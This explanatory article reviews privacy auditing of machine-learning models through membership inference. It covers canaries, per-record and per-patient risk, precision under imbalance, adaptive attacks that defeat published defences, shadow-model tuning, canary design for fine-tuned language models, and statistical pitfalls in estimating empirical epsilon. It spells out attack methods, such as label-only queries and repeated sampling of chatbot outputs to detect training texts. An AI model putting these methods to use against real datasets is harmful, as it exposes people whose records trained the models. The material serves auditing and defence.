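Few auditors could repeat the experiment on a large generative model, because measuring a single record's TPR at an FPR of 0.1% takes thousands of training runs. Aerni and colleagues also describe a method that needs only 64 models. It uses 500 canaries that resemble the most exposed records and adds each one to the training data of a random half of the models, which gives 32,000 guesses. On CIFAR-10, images with random wrong labels worked well as canaries, and the attack's success on them closely matched its success on the most exposed image. Five hundred randomly chosen images would have given about 4% again. Aerni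 and colleagues then used canaries to re-test five privacy defences, most of which had looked much safer on average.

### Exposure depends on the other records

A record's privacy risk depends on the rest of the dataset. A patient with a rare disease, for example, stands out less if fifty others in the dataset have it. Auditors usually draw a new training set for every model, which averages a record's risk over many possible datasets, although the developer will release a model trained on only one of them. *Lost in the Averages* (2024) instead keeps the rest of the dataset fixed and varies only the random starting weights. It finds that the usual method wrongly classes a substantial number of records as low risk, both for classifiers and for generators of synthetic data. Aerni and colleagues' figures for single images are also averages over datasets, because each of their models trained on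 a different half of CIFAR-10. An image that looked safe on average across all 20,000 models may have been exposed in some of them.

An auditor who suspects that certain records are at higher risk can test them as a group. *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* compares outliers and records with rare labels against randomly chosen records. If the auditor tests outlying members only against outlying non-members, the AUC measures how well the attack separates those two sets, but not whether a particular outlier is more exposed than an ordinary record. To test that, the audit also attacks outliers and random records together in one pool.

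### When members are rare among the candidates

The accuracy in an audit assumes equal numbers of members and non-members, and real attackers seldom face such a list. Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, give the example of a model trained on the patients a hospital admitted during an epidemic, where the non-members are everyone else in the city. The attacker then needs to know the precision, which is the share of "member" guesses that are right. If there are γ non-members for every member,

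precision = TPR / (TPR + γ × FPR)

Here are two invented attacks on a hospital model with 1,000 patients in its training data. The attacker's list contains those patients and 100,000 other residents, so γ is 100.

| Attack | TPR | FPR | Accuracy with equal numbers | Patients it identifies | Residents it wrongly accuses | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 99% | 1% | 99% | 990 | 1,000 | 50% |
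| Narrow | 2% | 0.001% | 51% | 20 | 1 | 95% |

The broad attack looks very strong in a balanced test, but half of its accusations here are false. The narrow attack identifies 20 patients with near certainty, even though a balanced test makes it look harmless. Jayaraman and colleagues use figures close to those of the broad attack to argue that the difference between TPR and FPR can grossly overstate the threat. Their argument seems to understate the threat, because a "member" guess raises the chance that a person on the list is a patient from about 1% to 50%, and an insurer or employer might act on that.

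Jayaraman and colleagues also ran attacks on small neural networks that classify shoppers by their purchases. The loss attack's best precision was 73% with equal numbers of members and non-members, but 21% with ten non-members for every member. Their own attack, Morgan, selects records whose loss is low, but not extremely low, and rises when the attacker adds a little random noise. Such a rise suggests that training has fitted the model closely to that record. Morgan's precision was 98% with equal numbers and 97.5% with ten non-members for every member.

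Morgan achieved this by flagging very few records as members. It found roughly ten of the 10,000 members, and almost all of its flags were correct. Its TPR was only about 0.1 percentage points above its FPR, which gives an accuracy of about 50.05% when there are equal numbers of members and non-members. An auditor who saw only the accuracy would have concluded that the attack had failed. The networks were far from private, since the loss attack reached an accuracy of about 81% with a threshold chosen for accuracy.

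### Patients with several records

In June 2026, *Nature* published *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, a study by Moritz Knolle, Martin Menten and colleagues. According to Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*, earlier studies had found that membership inference did no better than chance, but had measured only the average risk across patients. Knolle and colleagues audited diagnostic models on diverse medical datasets and measured the risk to each patient.

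Knolle and colleagues concluded that attackers can infer membership far more effectively than earlier assessments suggested. Nature Asia's *Privacy risks from medical AI models* (2026) reports that underrepresented groups may face disproportionately high risks, which current assessments do not take into account. This fits the CIFAR-10 result. A model that sees few patients from a group has less to generalise from, so it is more likely to memorise the ones it sees. Knolle and colleagues studied models for diagnosis, but the same reasoning applies to a model that generates scans or patient records.

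Averaging over patients is probably not the only reason the earlier results looked better. The Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML, 2026) attributes the new findings partly to "the right methods", so stronger attacks may explain some of the difference. Patients also often contribute several similar records, and an audit that tests records one at a time misses what an attacker can learn by combining them.

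For example, suppose that membership raises the attacker's score for an image by a quarter of a standard deviation, and that the scores follow bell curves. With one image per patient, the attacker's best accuracy is 55%. If a patient has 16 images, either all in the training data or all outside it, the attacker can add up the scores and reach 69%. This assumes that the errors in the 16 scores are independent. Similar images make the errors less independent, which reduces the gain, but repetition also makes a patient easier for the model to memorise.

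The Technical University of Munich (2026) reports that the researchers want developers to assess the risk to individual patients before releasing a model, and that they recommend strict control over access. One of the researchers, Georg Kaissis, describes differential privacy as an effective safeguard during training.

### Is the average ever the right measure?

A developer might reply that the most exposed record is a poor guide to a model's privacy. That record may be a clerical error, such as a picture of people labeled "truck", and the total number of people at risk may matter more. A training method that exposes ten people is better than one that exposes a thousand, even if the worst case is equally bad under both. Steinke and Ullman (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Average-Case Differential Privacy*, argue against guarantees that hold only on average, but accept that they might be useful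 in specific applications.

This is a good argument for counting the people at risk, but accuracy doesn't measure that number. An attack that is certain about a few members can have the same accuracy as one that is certain about nobody. A developer who cares about the total should estimate how many members an attacker can identify with confidence.

The objection that the worst case is unrepresentative is stronger against differential privacy, whose guarantee also covers datasets that nobody would ever collect. Aerni and colleagues partly agree, and they look for the most exposed records in a natural dataset instead of inventing the worst possible dataset. The images they found were already in CIFAR-10. In a hospital's data, the unusual record may belong to a real patient who has a rare disease or comes from a group the hospital seldom treats.

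Average accuracy over records measures how well an attacker does when picking targets at random, but real attackers can choose their targets. In LiRA, an attacker can use the shadow models to find records whose scores differ widely depending on whether a model was trained on them. This identifies the records worth attacking before the attacker queries the target model.

Steinke and Ullman make a related point about what attackers know. If someone published the average wealth of a hundred Amazon employees who had tested positive for COVID-19, and it was over a billion dollars, readers would suspect that Jeff Bezos was ill. A little noise would hide a typical employee's contribution to the average, but not his.

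They also show that an average-case guarantee can fail without any outliers. In their example, a dataset holds n people, each with d features and one secret, and every entry is +1 or −1 at random. An analyst chooses a weight for each feature. The system computes each person's weighted sum of features, multiplies it by that person's secret, and returns the total over all people with some noise. An attacker who knows Alex's features can use them as the weights:

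1. Alex's weighted sum is d, because each feature is multiplied by itself and gives 1. Alex therefore adds either +d or −d to the total, depending on the secret.
2. The other people's contributions are random and mostly cancel out. What remains is typically about √(nd).
3. With 100 people and 10,000 features, Alex contributes 10,000 in one direction or the other, and everyone else together contributes about 1,000. The sign of the total almost certainly reveals Alex's secret.

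Noise that matches one person's average effect would be on the order of √d, or 100 here, which is far too little to hide Alex. Matching the largest possible effect would take noise on the order of d, or 10,000. The average-case calculation described the data correctly, but it assumed the analyst chose the weights without knowing anything about the people in the data.

Steinke and Ullman add that nobody can retract a privacy leak once someone has noticed it. This matters to people deciding whether to contribute their data. Someone who doesn't know whether their record is unusual could reasonably treat the average risk as their own, but a patient with a rare disease knows their record is unusual and can't reasonably do the same. Knolle, who asked himself whether he would contribute his own data to train a medical model, told Physics World that "privacy that only works on average has little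 meaning".

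## How does a weak or badly configured attack make a model look private?

An attack's success gives only a lower bound on leakage, so anything that weakens the attack lowers the estimate. An auditor cannot detect the mistake from the result alone, because a weak attack on a leaky model can score the same as a strong attack on a private one. The auditor may have chosen the wrong attack, settings or canaries.

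### Attacks that ignore the defence

Some defences hide the signal an attack relies on but leave the memorised data in the model. The simplest is to mask the model's confidence. LiRA, for example, measures how confident a classifier is in a record's correct label. A developer can defeat it by altering the confidences the model reports, without changing its answers or the weights that hold the memorised data.

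HAMP, a defence for image classifiers, trains the model to be less confident and then alters the finished model's output. When someone submits a picture, HAMP also runs the model on random noise. It reports the confidences from the noise, rearranged to match the model's ranking of the labels for the picture. If the model ranks "cat" above "dog", "cat" still gets the higher reported confidence, but the sizes of both confidences come from the noise.

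Aerni and colleagues attacked HAMP with standard LiRA, which had a TPR of 2.1% at an FPR of 0.1%. Against an undefended model it had 13.4%. They then wrote an attack that uses only the predicted labels:

1. The attacker makes 18 versions of the image by mirroring it and shifting it by four pixels in various directions.
2. The attacker submits each version and notes whether the model's answer matches the label in the record.
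3. The attacker does the same with shadow models, and uses the results to fit a formula that turns the 18 answers into a probability of membership.

A model that has memorised an image tends to respond to slightly shifted copies of it much as it does to the original. The new attack, which uses these copies, nearly tripled the true positive rate, and Aerni and colleagues expect attacks of this kind to do better still with more computation. Similarly, an attack that needs token probabilities cannot run on a chatbot that returns only text, but an attacker can still ask for many continuations of a text and count how often the original words come back.

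An attack is adaptive if its designer knows exactly how the defence works and designs the attack around it. Aerni and colleagues used adaptive attacks to re-test five defences on CIFAR-10 image classifiers. They tuned each defence to give as much privacy as possible while the classifier still labelled at least 88% of test images correctly. They also tested on canaries suited to each defence instead of randomly chosen records, because an average TPR of 4% over random records had hidden an image with a TPR of 99.9%. The table gives the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% before and after these changes.

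| Defence | Test accuracy | Standard LiRA, random images | Adapted audit | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP | 88% | 2.1% | 28.5% | Label-only attack, wrongly labelled images |
| RelaxLoss | 89% | 2.2% | 74.1% | Wrongly labelled images |
| SELENA | 93% | 6.8% | 52.7% | Wrongly labelled images with duplicates |
| DFKD | 92% | 1.3% | 72.2% | Wrongly labelled images |
| Self-supervised (SimCLR) | 88% | 5.8% | 40.6% | Attack on the encoder, images from another dataset |
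| Self-supervised (MoCo) | 88% | 2.0% | 65.0% | Attack on the encoder, images from another dataset |
| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | 88% | 0.7% | 2.7% | Strongest of three kinds of canary |
| DP-SGD, high accuracy | 91% | 2.2% | 9.5% | Strongest of three kinds of canary |

Only HAMP and the self-supervised models needed a new attack. For the other three defences, standard LiRA was enough once the audit used the right canaries. Even for HAMP, the new attack accounts for only part of the increase in TPR. On wrongly labelled images, its TPR was somewhat more than ten percentage points higher than LiRA's.

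RelaxLoss is designed to keep the training loss from falling too low. Whenever the average loss of a batch drops below a set level, it adjusts the weights to raise the loss. But the level applies to the average, so the model can still fit one odd image very closely.

Data-free knowledge distillation (DFKD) trains a teacher model on the private images and trains a generator to produce synthetic ones. A student model learns from the synthetic images and the teacher's outputs on them, and the developer releases only the student. Earlier researchers had argued that this was private because the synthetic images did not look like the real ones. DFKD leaked the least of any defence on random images but the second most on wrongly labelled ones. Aerni and colleagues tried to design a stronger attack on it and failed, so even the measured 72.2% may understate the leakage.

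SELENA trains 25 teachers on overlapping parts of the data. For each training image, the student learns only from teachers that did not have that image. SELENA's developers proved that this step leaks nothing about an image's membership if the attacker asks only about that image, but the proof does not cover similar images. Suppose the data contains a bird with the label "aeroplane" and a near-identical bird with the correct label. Some of the teachers used for the second bird have trained on the first one and will answer "aeroplane", which passes the wrong label to the student.

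The developers had thought such pairs unlikely, but Aerni and colleagues found some in CIFAR-10. Wrongly labelled images alone gave a TPR of 13.8%, and adding duplicates raised it to 52.7%. The attack was limited because the duplicate was in the training data only half the time. When every model's training data included a copy with the same wrong label, the TPR was 99.7%, although CIFAR-10 seems to contain no duplicates that share a wrong label.

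The self-supervised models learn in two stages. An encoder first learns to describe images without labels, by producing similar descriptions for altered copies of the same image. A small classifier then learns the labels from these descriptions. LiRA measures confidence in the label, but most of the memorisation happens in the encoder. The adapted attack therefore compares the encoder's descriptions of two altered copies, which are more alike if the image was in the training data. Because the models reproduced only 1.3% of wrong labels, these do not work as canaries, and the audit used unusual images from a different dataset instead.

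This comparison is less fair than the others because the adapted attack had access to the encoder and standard LiRA did not. On random images, an adapted attack that used only the final output raised the TPR for MoCo from 2.0% to 3.6%, while access to the encoder raised it to 23.6%. A developer who keeps the encoder private could reasonably object to the higher figure.

#### A baseline tuned for accuracy

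Developers of such defences usually claim that their models are more accurate than models trained with DP-SGD. But none of the original evaluations used a DP-SGD model with more than 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Aerni and colleagues reduced the noise until DP-SGD was about as accurate as the other defences. This made the formal guarantee meaningless, with a proven ε above 3,000 at 88% accuracy and above 100 million at 91%. Yet these models resisted the attacks much better than the other defences did. At 88% accuracy, the attack's TPR was 2.7% for DP-SGD and 28.5% for HAMP.

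DP-SGD's advantage disappeared when Aerni and colleagues pushed accuracy higher. At about 92% accuracy, its TPR was 63.2%, and SELENA was more accurate and leaked less. DP-SGD's low figures also come from failed attacks. The researchers used LiRA because they knew of no adaptive attack that beats it on the final DP-SGD model, and a better attack could still raise the figures.

### Shadow models with the wrong settings

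Even a suitable attack can fail if its shadow models do not behave like the target. Training depends on hyperparameters, settings the developer chooses in advance, such as the learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment) and the batch size (the number of records per step). A developer auditing its own model can look these up, but an outside auditor may have to guess, for example by choosing the settings that make the shadow models most accurate.

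Pradhan and colleagues found that LiRA is much weaker when the shadow models' hyperparameters are tuned for accuracy instead of copied from the target. They tested this on image classifiers fine-tuned on 50 or 100 images per class. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack with accuracy-tuned shadow models had on average only 25% of the true-positive rate it had with the target's hyperparameters.

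Two models can be equally accurate but differ in confidence. In the earlier LiRA example, the shadow models' scores averaged 4 with the record and 2 without it, and a target score of 4.2 was 11 times as likely under the "with" curve. Suppose the attacker's settings make every shadow model more confident, raising the averages to 6 and 4. The same score of 4.2 is now about five times as likely under the "without" curve, so the attacker would mistake a member for a non-member. A different threshold could correct this if the shift changed every record's ratio equally, but it generally does not.

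Pradhan and colleagues' solution is to choose the settings whose scores look most like the target's:

1. The attacker searches for accurate settings on several shadow datasets, which gives a list of candidates.
2. For each candidate, the attacker trains one or more shadow models.
3. The attacker runs each shadow dataset through both the target and the shadow model trained on it, and fits a bell curve to each model's scores.
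4. The attacker measures how far apart the two curves are, averages this over the shadow datasets, and keeps the candidate with the smallest average.

The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical curves. If the target's curve has mean μ_T and standard deviation σ_T, and the shadow model's has μ_S and σ_S, it is

½ × [(μ_S − μ_T)² / σ_S² + σ_T² / σ_S² − ln(σ_T² / σ_S²) − 1]

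Suppose the target's scores have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. A candidate with a mean of 5 and the same standard deviation has a divergence of 2. A second candidate, with a mean of 3.2 and a standard deviation of 1.1, has a divergence of about 0.025. The attacker would therefore choose the second candidate, even if its models were slightly less accurate.

Matching the scores restored the attack to nearly the strength it had with the target's own hyperparameters. It also takes fewer training runs than tuning every shadow model for accuracy. If each search takes 20 trials, tuning all the models in an attack with 128 shadow models takes 2,560 runs. Matching the scores takes 447 runs with 16 candidates and one model for each, which was enough in Pradhan and colleagues' tests. They conclude that keeping hyperparameters secret does not protect a model.

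The attack weakened more when the shadow models had a different architecture (internal design) from the target's. Its TPR at an FPR of 0.1% fell by nearly 93%, even with matched scores. Suppose the best-configured attack in an audit has a TPR of 8% at that FPR. Ignoring sampling error and δ, this gives an empirical epsilon of ln(8 / 0.1), or 4.4. If the TPR fell by the averages Pradhan and colleagues found, tuning the shadow models for accuracy would lower the epsilon to 3.0, and using the wrong architecture would lower it to 1.7, even though the target model is the same in all three cases.

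The experiments used classifiers, but an auditor who trains shadow or reference models to test a generative model faces the same problem. Fine-tuned language models are easier to audit in one respect, because the auditor can often use the original model as the reference instead of imitating the developer's training.

#### Scores that discard information

The way an attack calculates its score can also weaken it. A widely used attack called RMIA (robust membership inference attack) compares the tested record with a set of other records from the same source. For each record, it calculates how much more probable the record is under the target model than under reference models. The score is the share of comparison records that the tested record beats by a chosen margin. With 1,000 comparison records, there are only 1,001 possible scores, and all tested records that beat the whole set are tied,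 though these may be the ones an attacker most wants to rank.

*Information-Theoretic Membership Inference for Granular Quantification of Memorization* (Tao and Shokri, 2026) replaces the count with an average of logarithms, which can take any value. The new attack outperformed RMIA on tables, images and text, and needed far fewer comparison records. So even an auditor who had used RMIA, the previous best attack, would have underestimated the leakage.

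They also criticise giving a whole text one score. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models on texts with the personal information marked, and found that a text's overall score was a poor indicator of whether the model had memorised the private parts. The highest-scoring texts were mostly ones whose ordinary words the model had memorised.

For example, suppose a 300-token email contains a three-token door code, and training on the email raises the code's log-probability by 4 in total. If each token's score also varies randomly and independently with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard deviation of the whole email's score is about 5.2, which easily hides the increase. For the code alone, it is about 0.5, and the increase is obvious. To score the code alone, an auditor has to know which tokens are sensitive, which is easy for canaries but harder for real emails.

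### Canaries that the model can memorise

If a model can't memorise the canaries, an audit will find no leak even if the model has memorised other records. It seems natural to use the strangest possible text, because nothing else in the training data would make it more probable. But Mitchell and colleagues found that text can be too strange for a language model to learn. They compared several kinds of canary in Gemma 3 models fine-tuned on the Enron emails:

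- Random canaries are 60 tokens drawn uniformly from the model's vocabulary of about 260,000.
- Templated canaries are the self-introductions with invented names and addresses.
- Rare-bigram canaries, which Panda and colleagues proposed in 2025, repeat a pair of tokens 30 times. Each token occurs once in the training data, but the two never occur together.
- High-temperature canaries are emails that a language model writes with extra randomness.

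Temperature controls how strongly a language model favours its most probable next token. If the model gives one token a 90% probability and another 10%, a temperature of 2 changes these to 75% and 25%. At a temperature of 1, Mitchell and colleagues' canaries read like ordinary office emails. At 2, they start normally and drift into nonsense, and at 3 they look almost random. But each token still depends on the ones before it, which makes the text easier to learn than truly random tokens.

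In the 12-billion-parameter model, high-temperature canaries gave the strongest membership inference however often the training data repeated them. Random canaries did worse unless each appeared 30 times. The fine-tuning method helps explain this. Mitchell and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. A number called the rank determines how many there are. They varied the rank in a smaller model with one billion parameters, repeating each canary ten times:

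| Weights trained | Best canaries |
|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 4 | Temperature 0.8 to 1 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | Temperature 1.5 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | Temperature 2 |
| All weights | Every temperature above 1, and random tokens, gave a perfect score |

An auditor who had tested random canaries only with full fine-tuning would have found that they worked perfectly. The auditor might then have used them on a low-rank model that could hardly learn them.

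Mitchell and colleagues report results as μ, which measures how easily an attack's scores separate members from non-members. It is the distance between the centers of two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, that are equally easy to tell apart. With 3,000 canaries in each group, a perfect attack gives a μ of 7.17. They treat values above 1.35 as a concerning leak. At 1.35, the attack can have a true positive rate of 75% with a false positive rate of 25%, which is an accuracy of 75%.

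When Mitchell and colleagues trained the smaller model with DP-SGD and very little noise, the audit's result depended on the type of canary. Each canary appeared only once. The proven guarantee was worthless, with a μ of about 13,000, but the μ measured with random, templated and rare-bigram canaries stayed below 1.35, as it did with real emails held back from the dataset. Only high-temperature canaries gave a higher value. An auditor using any of the older designs would have found no concerning leak at a noise level that Mitchell and colleagues consider unsafe.

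Canaries can also weaken one another. Aerni and colleagues give the example of an auditor who notices that a picture of a boat on land leaks badly and plants hundreds of similar pictures. The model then learns that boats can be on land, and no longer has to memorise each picture. They recommend making canaries as independent of one another as possible. Random wrong labels work well for ordinary classifiers because they contain no pattern for the model to learn. The invented self-introductions may have the same problem as the boat pictures, since they all share one template, which the model can learn without memorising any of the names.

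### A filter that removes unusual records

The outlier filter that Modi and colleagues added to DP-SGD works against canaries in general. After each pass through the data, it permanently removes the records with the highest scores. A record's score is normally the largest entry in its gradient, which tends to be high for records the model fits poorly. On CIFAR-10, the filter removed five images from each of the ten classes per pass, which came to 10% of the dataset after 100 passes.

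DP-SGD's proven ε still holds after the filtering because a record's score depends only on that record and the current model, whose weights already include the noise. Suppose four people's records have scores of 9, 7, 4 and 2, and the filter removes the top two, leaving 4 and 2. If Alex joins with a score of 8, the filter removes 9 and 8 instead, leaving 7, 4 and 2. The two filtered datasets still differ by one record, so the usual proof applies to the next training step. If the scores depended on an average over all records, adding Alex's could change every score, and the filtered datasets might differ by many records.

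On handwritten digits, with a proven ε of 10, the filter lowered the empirical epsilon from 3.7 to 0 for a blank image and from 2.45 to 0.69 for a wrongly labelled digit. The method used to choose thresholds tends to raise these estimates. In three of the 25 main comparisons, the estimate was higher with the filter, possibly by chance. When an audit tested 500 wrongly labelled images as a group, the estimate fell only from 3.54 to 2.67. Test accuracy dropped by at most 1.5 percentage points in 24 of the 25 comparisons, and from 87.7% to 83.1% in the other, a classifier of shoppers.

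#### Real protection or a blind spot?

Modi and colleagues allow two explanations for the low estimates, and one of them, real protection, is plausible for the canaries themselves. If the filter removes a canary early, most of the training happens without it, and the final model may keep little trace of it. The proven ε does not reflect this because it also covers an attacker who sees every intermediate model. But a removed canary provides little evidence about the records that stay in the training data. To test whether those records are protected, the auditor needs a canary that also stays in and still leaks.

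Modi and colleagues tried to make a canary that the filter would not remove. They took an image with a wrong label and altered its pixels step by step, rewarding changes that made the wrong label easier to learn and penalising a gradient above the filter's cut-off. The filter had been removing such images after about six of the 100 passes, and the best altered version lasted about 17. The alterations also made the image a worse canary, since its empirical epsilon without the filter fell from 2.45 to 1.96. In a version of the experiment without differential privacy, they also ran the label-only attack that had broken HAMP, and its TPR was only 0.95% at an FPR of 0.1%.

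An attacker who could insert gradients directly, instead of images, did much better. In one test, the attacker planted 500 identical gradients just below the cut-off. The filter never removed them, and the empirical epsilon was 27.26 with or without it. In another, the attacker planted 500 gradients of size 1 and 600 of size 5/6 pointing the opposite way, so the two groups cancelled out. The filter removed the first group, leaving nothing to cancel the second, and the empirical epsilon rose from 4.43 to 27.26. These figures measure the leakage of hundreds of canaries together, so they do not contradict a proven ε of 10 for one record.

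The second test shows that the filter can create a leak as well as prevent one. Creating one requires an unrealistically powerful attacker, and Modi and colleagues could not reproduce the effect with actual inputs because they could not control the size of the gradients well enough. On this evidence, the filter protects against known canaries, but its protection against better ones is uncertain. All of their experiments used classifiers, but an auditor of a language model should still check that the developer's data cleaning has not removed the canaries, since many are strange or repetitive texts of the kind that cleaning is meant to catch.

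#### Who gets filtered out

Modi and colleagues also tested whether the filter removes members of minority groups more often. They used coloured handwritten digits, split into even and odd classes. Most even digits were red and most odd digits were blue, with a minority of each class in the other colour. The table shows the share of each group that the filter removed, as a range over the two classes.

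| Majority's share of each class | Minority digits removed | Majority digits removed |
|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 100% | 1.1–1.2% |
| 95% | 21–28% | 0.3–0.6% |
| 90% | 9–12% | 0.5–0.8% |
| 75% | 3–4% | 0.8–1.1% |

The minority digits also needed the most protection. Without the filter, and with a minority of 25%, a minority canary had an empirical epsilon of 1.15, compared with 0.04 for a majority one. The filter protects such records by leaving them out, which makes the model perform worse on the minority. If a hospital trained a generator of patient records this way, patients with rare diseases might be safer from membership inference, but the generator would probably produce few realistic records of those diseases.

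## How does searching over attacks and settings inflate the estimate?

An auditor who worries that one attack may be too weak will try several, at many thresholds and with different canaries, and report the strongest result. But an attack's measured accuracy depends partly on luck, and the highest of many results is usually a lucky one, so it overstates what the attack can do.

Suppose an auditor tries 50 useless attacks, each making 200 guesses with a true accuracy of 50%. The standard deviation of each attack's measured accuracy is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The highest of 50 independent values from a bell curve is on average about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the best attack will have a measured accuracy of about 58% on average. If the auditor runs that attack on 200 new records, its expected accuracy is still 50%.

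An accuracy of 58% would imply that ε is at least ln(0.58 / 0.42), or 0.32. The usual allowance for chance doesn't correct for this, because it assumes the auditor ran only one attack. One attack needs 113 correct guesses out of 200 to beat chance with 95% confidence, and the best of the 50 typically has about 116. If each useless attack has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of the 50 passes is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%.

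Trying many thresholds on one set of scores inflates the estimate less, because neighbouring thresholds give nearly the same guesses. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, measured the effect in simulated audits where they knew the true leakage. The scores came from two bell curves of equal width, one for models trained with the record and one for models trained without it. A 95% confidence lower bound should exceed the true value in at most 5% of audits. When the auditor kept the best threshold, the bound was too high in up to 19.4% of audits.

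That figure came from audits with 10,000 scores on each side. With 100 scores on each side, the bound was too high in at most 3.3% of audits, because the standard confidence intervals are conservative enough to offset the error. More data brings the bound closer to the true value but also makes the bound more likely to slightly exceed it.

If a regulator treats any bound above the claimed ε as a violation, overestimates could cause up to one correct program in five to fail a privacy audit. Inflated bounds also make proven guarantees look tighter than anyone has shown them to be.

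### Held-out tests and the Bonferroni correction

To get a valid lower bound, the auditor chooses the attack and threshold with one set of models, then counts errors on newly trained ones. Tramèr and colleagues used this method to refute the privacy claim of Backpropagation Clipping. Auditors usually allow for chance with Clopper–Pearson confidence intervals, which use exact binomial probabilities.

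Modi and colleagues describe a common shortcut that skips the new models. The auditor tries every threshold on the same models, calculates a bound for each as if it were the only one, and reports the highest. Modi and colleagues name five published audits that did some version of this. Nasr and colleagues (2023), who ran one of them, acknowledge that the method is "technically not valid" but note that it has become common.

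One way to fix this is to hold out some of the models, as in the procedure above. The other is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted chance of error by the number of tests. With 50 attacks, each is tested at the 0.1% level instead of 5%, which raises the threshold from 113 correct guesses out of 200 to 123. The chance that at least one useless attack passes is then at most 5%. But attacks that work are also more likely to fail the test. An attack with a true accuracy of 60% would reach 113 about 86% of the time and 123 only about 36% of the time.

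Both fixes greatly reduced the estimates in Modi and colleagues' experiments. Holding out models often made the bounds 3 to 10 times looser, and the Bonferroni correction often reduced them to almost zero. They audited ordinary DP-SGD in 25 settings, with proven ε from 2 to 10. With the shortcut, 19 of the 25 audits gave an empirical ε above zero. When they held out half the models, only 4 did.

Those zeros are poor evidence of privacy. Most of the audits used 200 models with the canary and 200 without, and holding out half leaves few for the final count. Suppose a threshold flags 11 of the models trained with the canary and one of those trained without it. The raw estimate is ln(11), or 2.4, but the bound, which allows for chance, is zero.

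With half of the models held out, filtered and ordinary training both had an empirical epsilon of zero in 21 of the 25 settings, so we cannot tell from those settings whether the outlier filter helped. Modi and colleagues used the inflated estimates for their main results because these are the least favourable to their filter. This is a reasonable way to test a defence, but it also inflates the estimates for ordinary training, so it can exaggerate the filter's improvement.

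Dorseuil and colleagues reproduced the main experiments of six earlier audits. They kept each attack the same and changed only how they calculated the bound. Five of the six original bounds were based on the best result, without a correction for selecting it, and valid methods lowered those bounds by 5% to 93%. The table shows the results for Nasr and colleagues' audit of an image classifier, averaged over 16 repetitions.

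| Proven ε | Bound with the best threshold | Best valid bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 3.11 | 1.84 |
| 8 | 6.83 | 5.38 |
| 16 | 14.08 | 11.95 |

Selection bias explains only part of the difference, because the valid methods are also overcautious. In the simulations, their bounds exceeded the true value in fewer than 0.5% of audits, when 5% would have been acceptable. Better methods might reduce the difference.

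Dorseuil and colleagues recommend splitting the scores into five parts, choosing a threshold on one part and calculating the bound on the other four. The auditor repeats this for each part and reports the highest bound after a Bonferroni correction for five tests. This raised the bounds by 16% to 40% in the one earlier audit that had used held-out data. The auditor must choose the correction method before seeing the scores, because picking the best of several valid bounds brings the bias back.

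### Extrapolating from a Gaussian curve

Many audits also raise their estimates by assuming a shape for the curve that links the attack's TPR and FPR. The usual assumption is that this is the curve for two equally wide bell curves separated by μ, the measure that Mitchell and colleagues use. One measured point then determines the whole curve:

μ = Φ⁻¹(TPR) − Φ⁻¹(FPR)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The auditor converts μ to ε with a second formula:

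δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε × Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2)

Suppose the attack has a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 15.9%, after allowing for chance. The direct calculation gives an ε of at least ln(50 / 15.9), or 1.15. The Gaussian method gives μ = 1, which means an ε of about 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The higher figure comes from a part of the curve where the FPR is about one in two million. The auditor has never observed an FPR that low, and measuring it would take millions of models.

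The conversion is valid if the true curve is Gaussian, as it is when a procedure adds Gaussian noise to a sum and publishes the result. But Modi and colleagues give two simple examples where the curve isn't Gaussian. In one, the procedure randomly leaves out a single record with probability one half, much as DP-SGD picks a random batch at each step, and then adds noise. In the other, a random result in the procedure's first step determines whether its second step uses the record, and the attacker sees only the output of the second step.

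In both examples, the output without the record follows a bell curve, and the output with it follows an equal mixture of that curve and a copy shifted up by one standard deviation. The estimate of μ then depends on the threshold. It is 0.44 at an FPR of 50% and 0.66 at an FPR of 2.3%. With δ = 10⁻⁵, these estimates correspond to ε values of 1.7 and 2.7, while the true ε is 3.5.

The extrapolation gives too low an ε here, but it can also give one that is far too high. Suppose a procedure outputs only a yes or no about whether Alex's record is in the data, and the answer is right 73.1% of the time. The TPR is 73.1% and the FPR is 26.9%, so μ is 1.23. The extrapolated ε is then about 5.6, while the true ε is 1.

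DP-SGD is somewhere between these toy cases and the ideal one. Dorseuil and colleagues consider the Gaussian curve a good approximation for it, and there is a proof that the combined curve of many similar noisy steps approaches a Gaussian. Modi and colleagues object that the proof assumes the attacker sees the output of every step. It does not cover the usual attacker, who has only the finished model.

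The next table shows the combined effect of the two shortcuts. All figures are Modi and colleagues' estimates for a blank image among handwritten digits, with ordinary DP-SGD.

| Method | 400 models | 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian curve, threshold chosen on the same models | 3.71 | 4.01 |
| Gaussian curve, half of the models held out | 1.58 | 2.31 |
| Direct calculation, threshold chosen on the same models | 1.07 | 1.44 |
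| Direct calculation, half of the models held out | 0.18 | 0.89 |

The attack and the training method are the same throughout, but the estimate from 400 models can be 3.71 or 0.18 depending on the calculation. Only the last row gives a valid lower bound without assuming anything about the curve.

### How current tools choose a threshold

*PrivacyGuard* (Melis, Grange and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's open-source auditing library, which works on classifiers and language models. One of its methods calculates an empirical epsilon at almost 200 thresholds, spaced so that the true positive rate or the false positive rate takes every whole percentage from 1% to 99%. It repeats this on random subsamples of the canaries to get a 95% confidence interval for each threshold. The final figure is the highest upper bound among these intervals.

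The method takes the best threshold and then the upper end of its interval, and both choices raise the estimate. In one of Melis and colleagues' examples, the interval for an attack on an image classifier ran from −0.75 to 1.76 at a TPR of 1%. That is consistent with no leakage, but the method would report at least 1.76. Such a figure might be useful as a warning, but it cannot show that a claimed ε is false.

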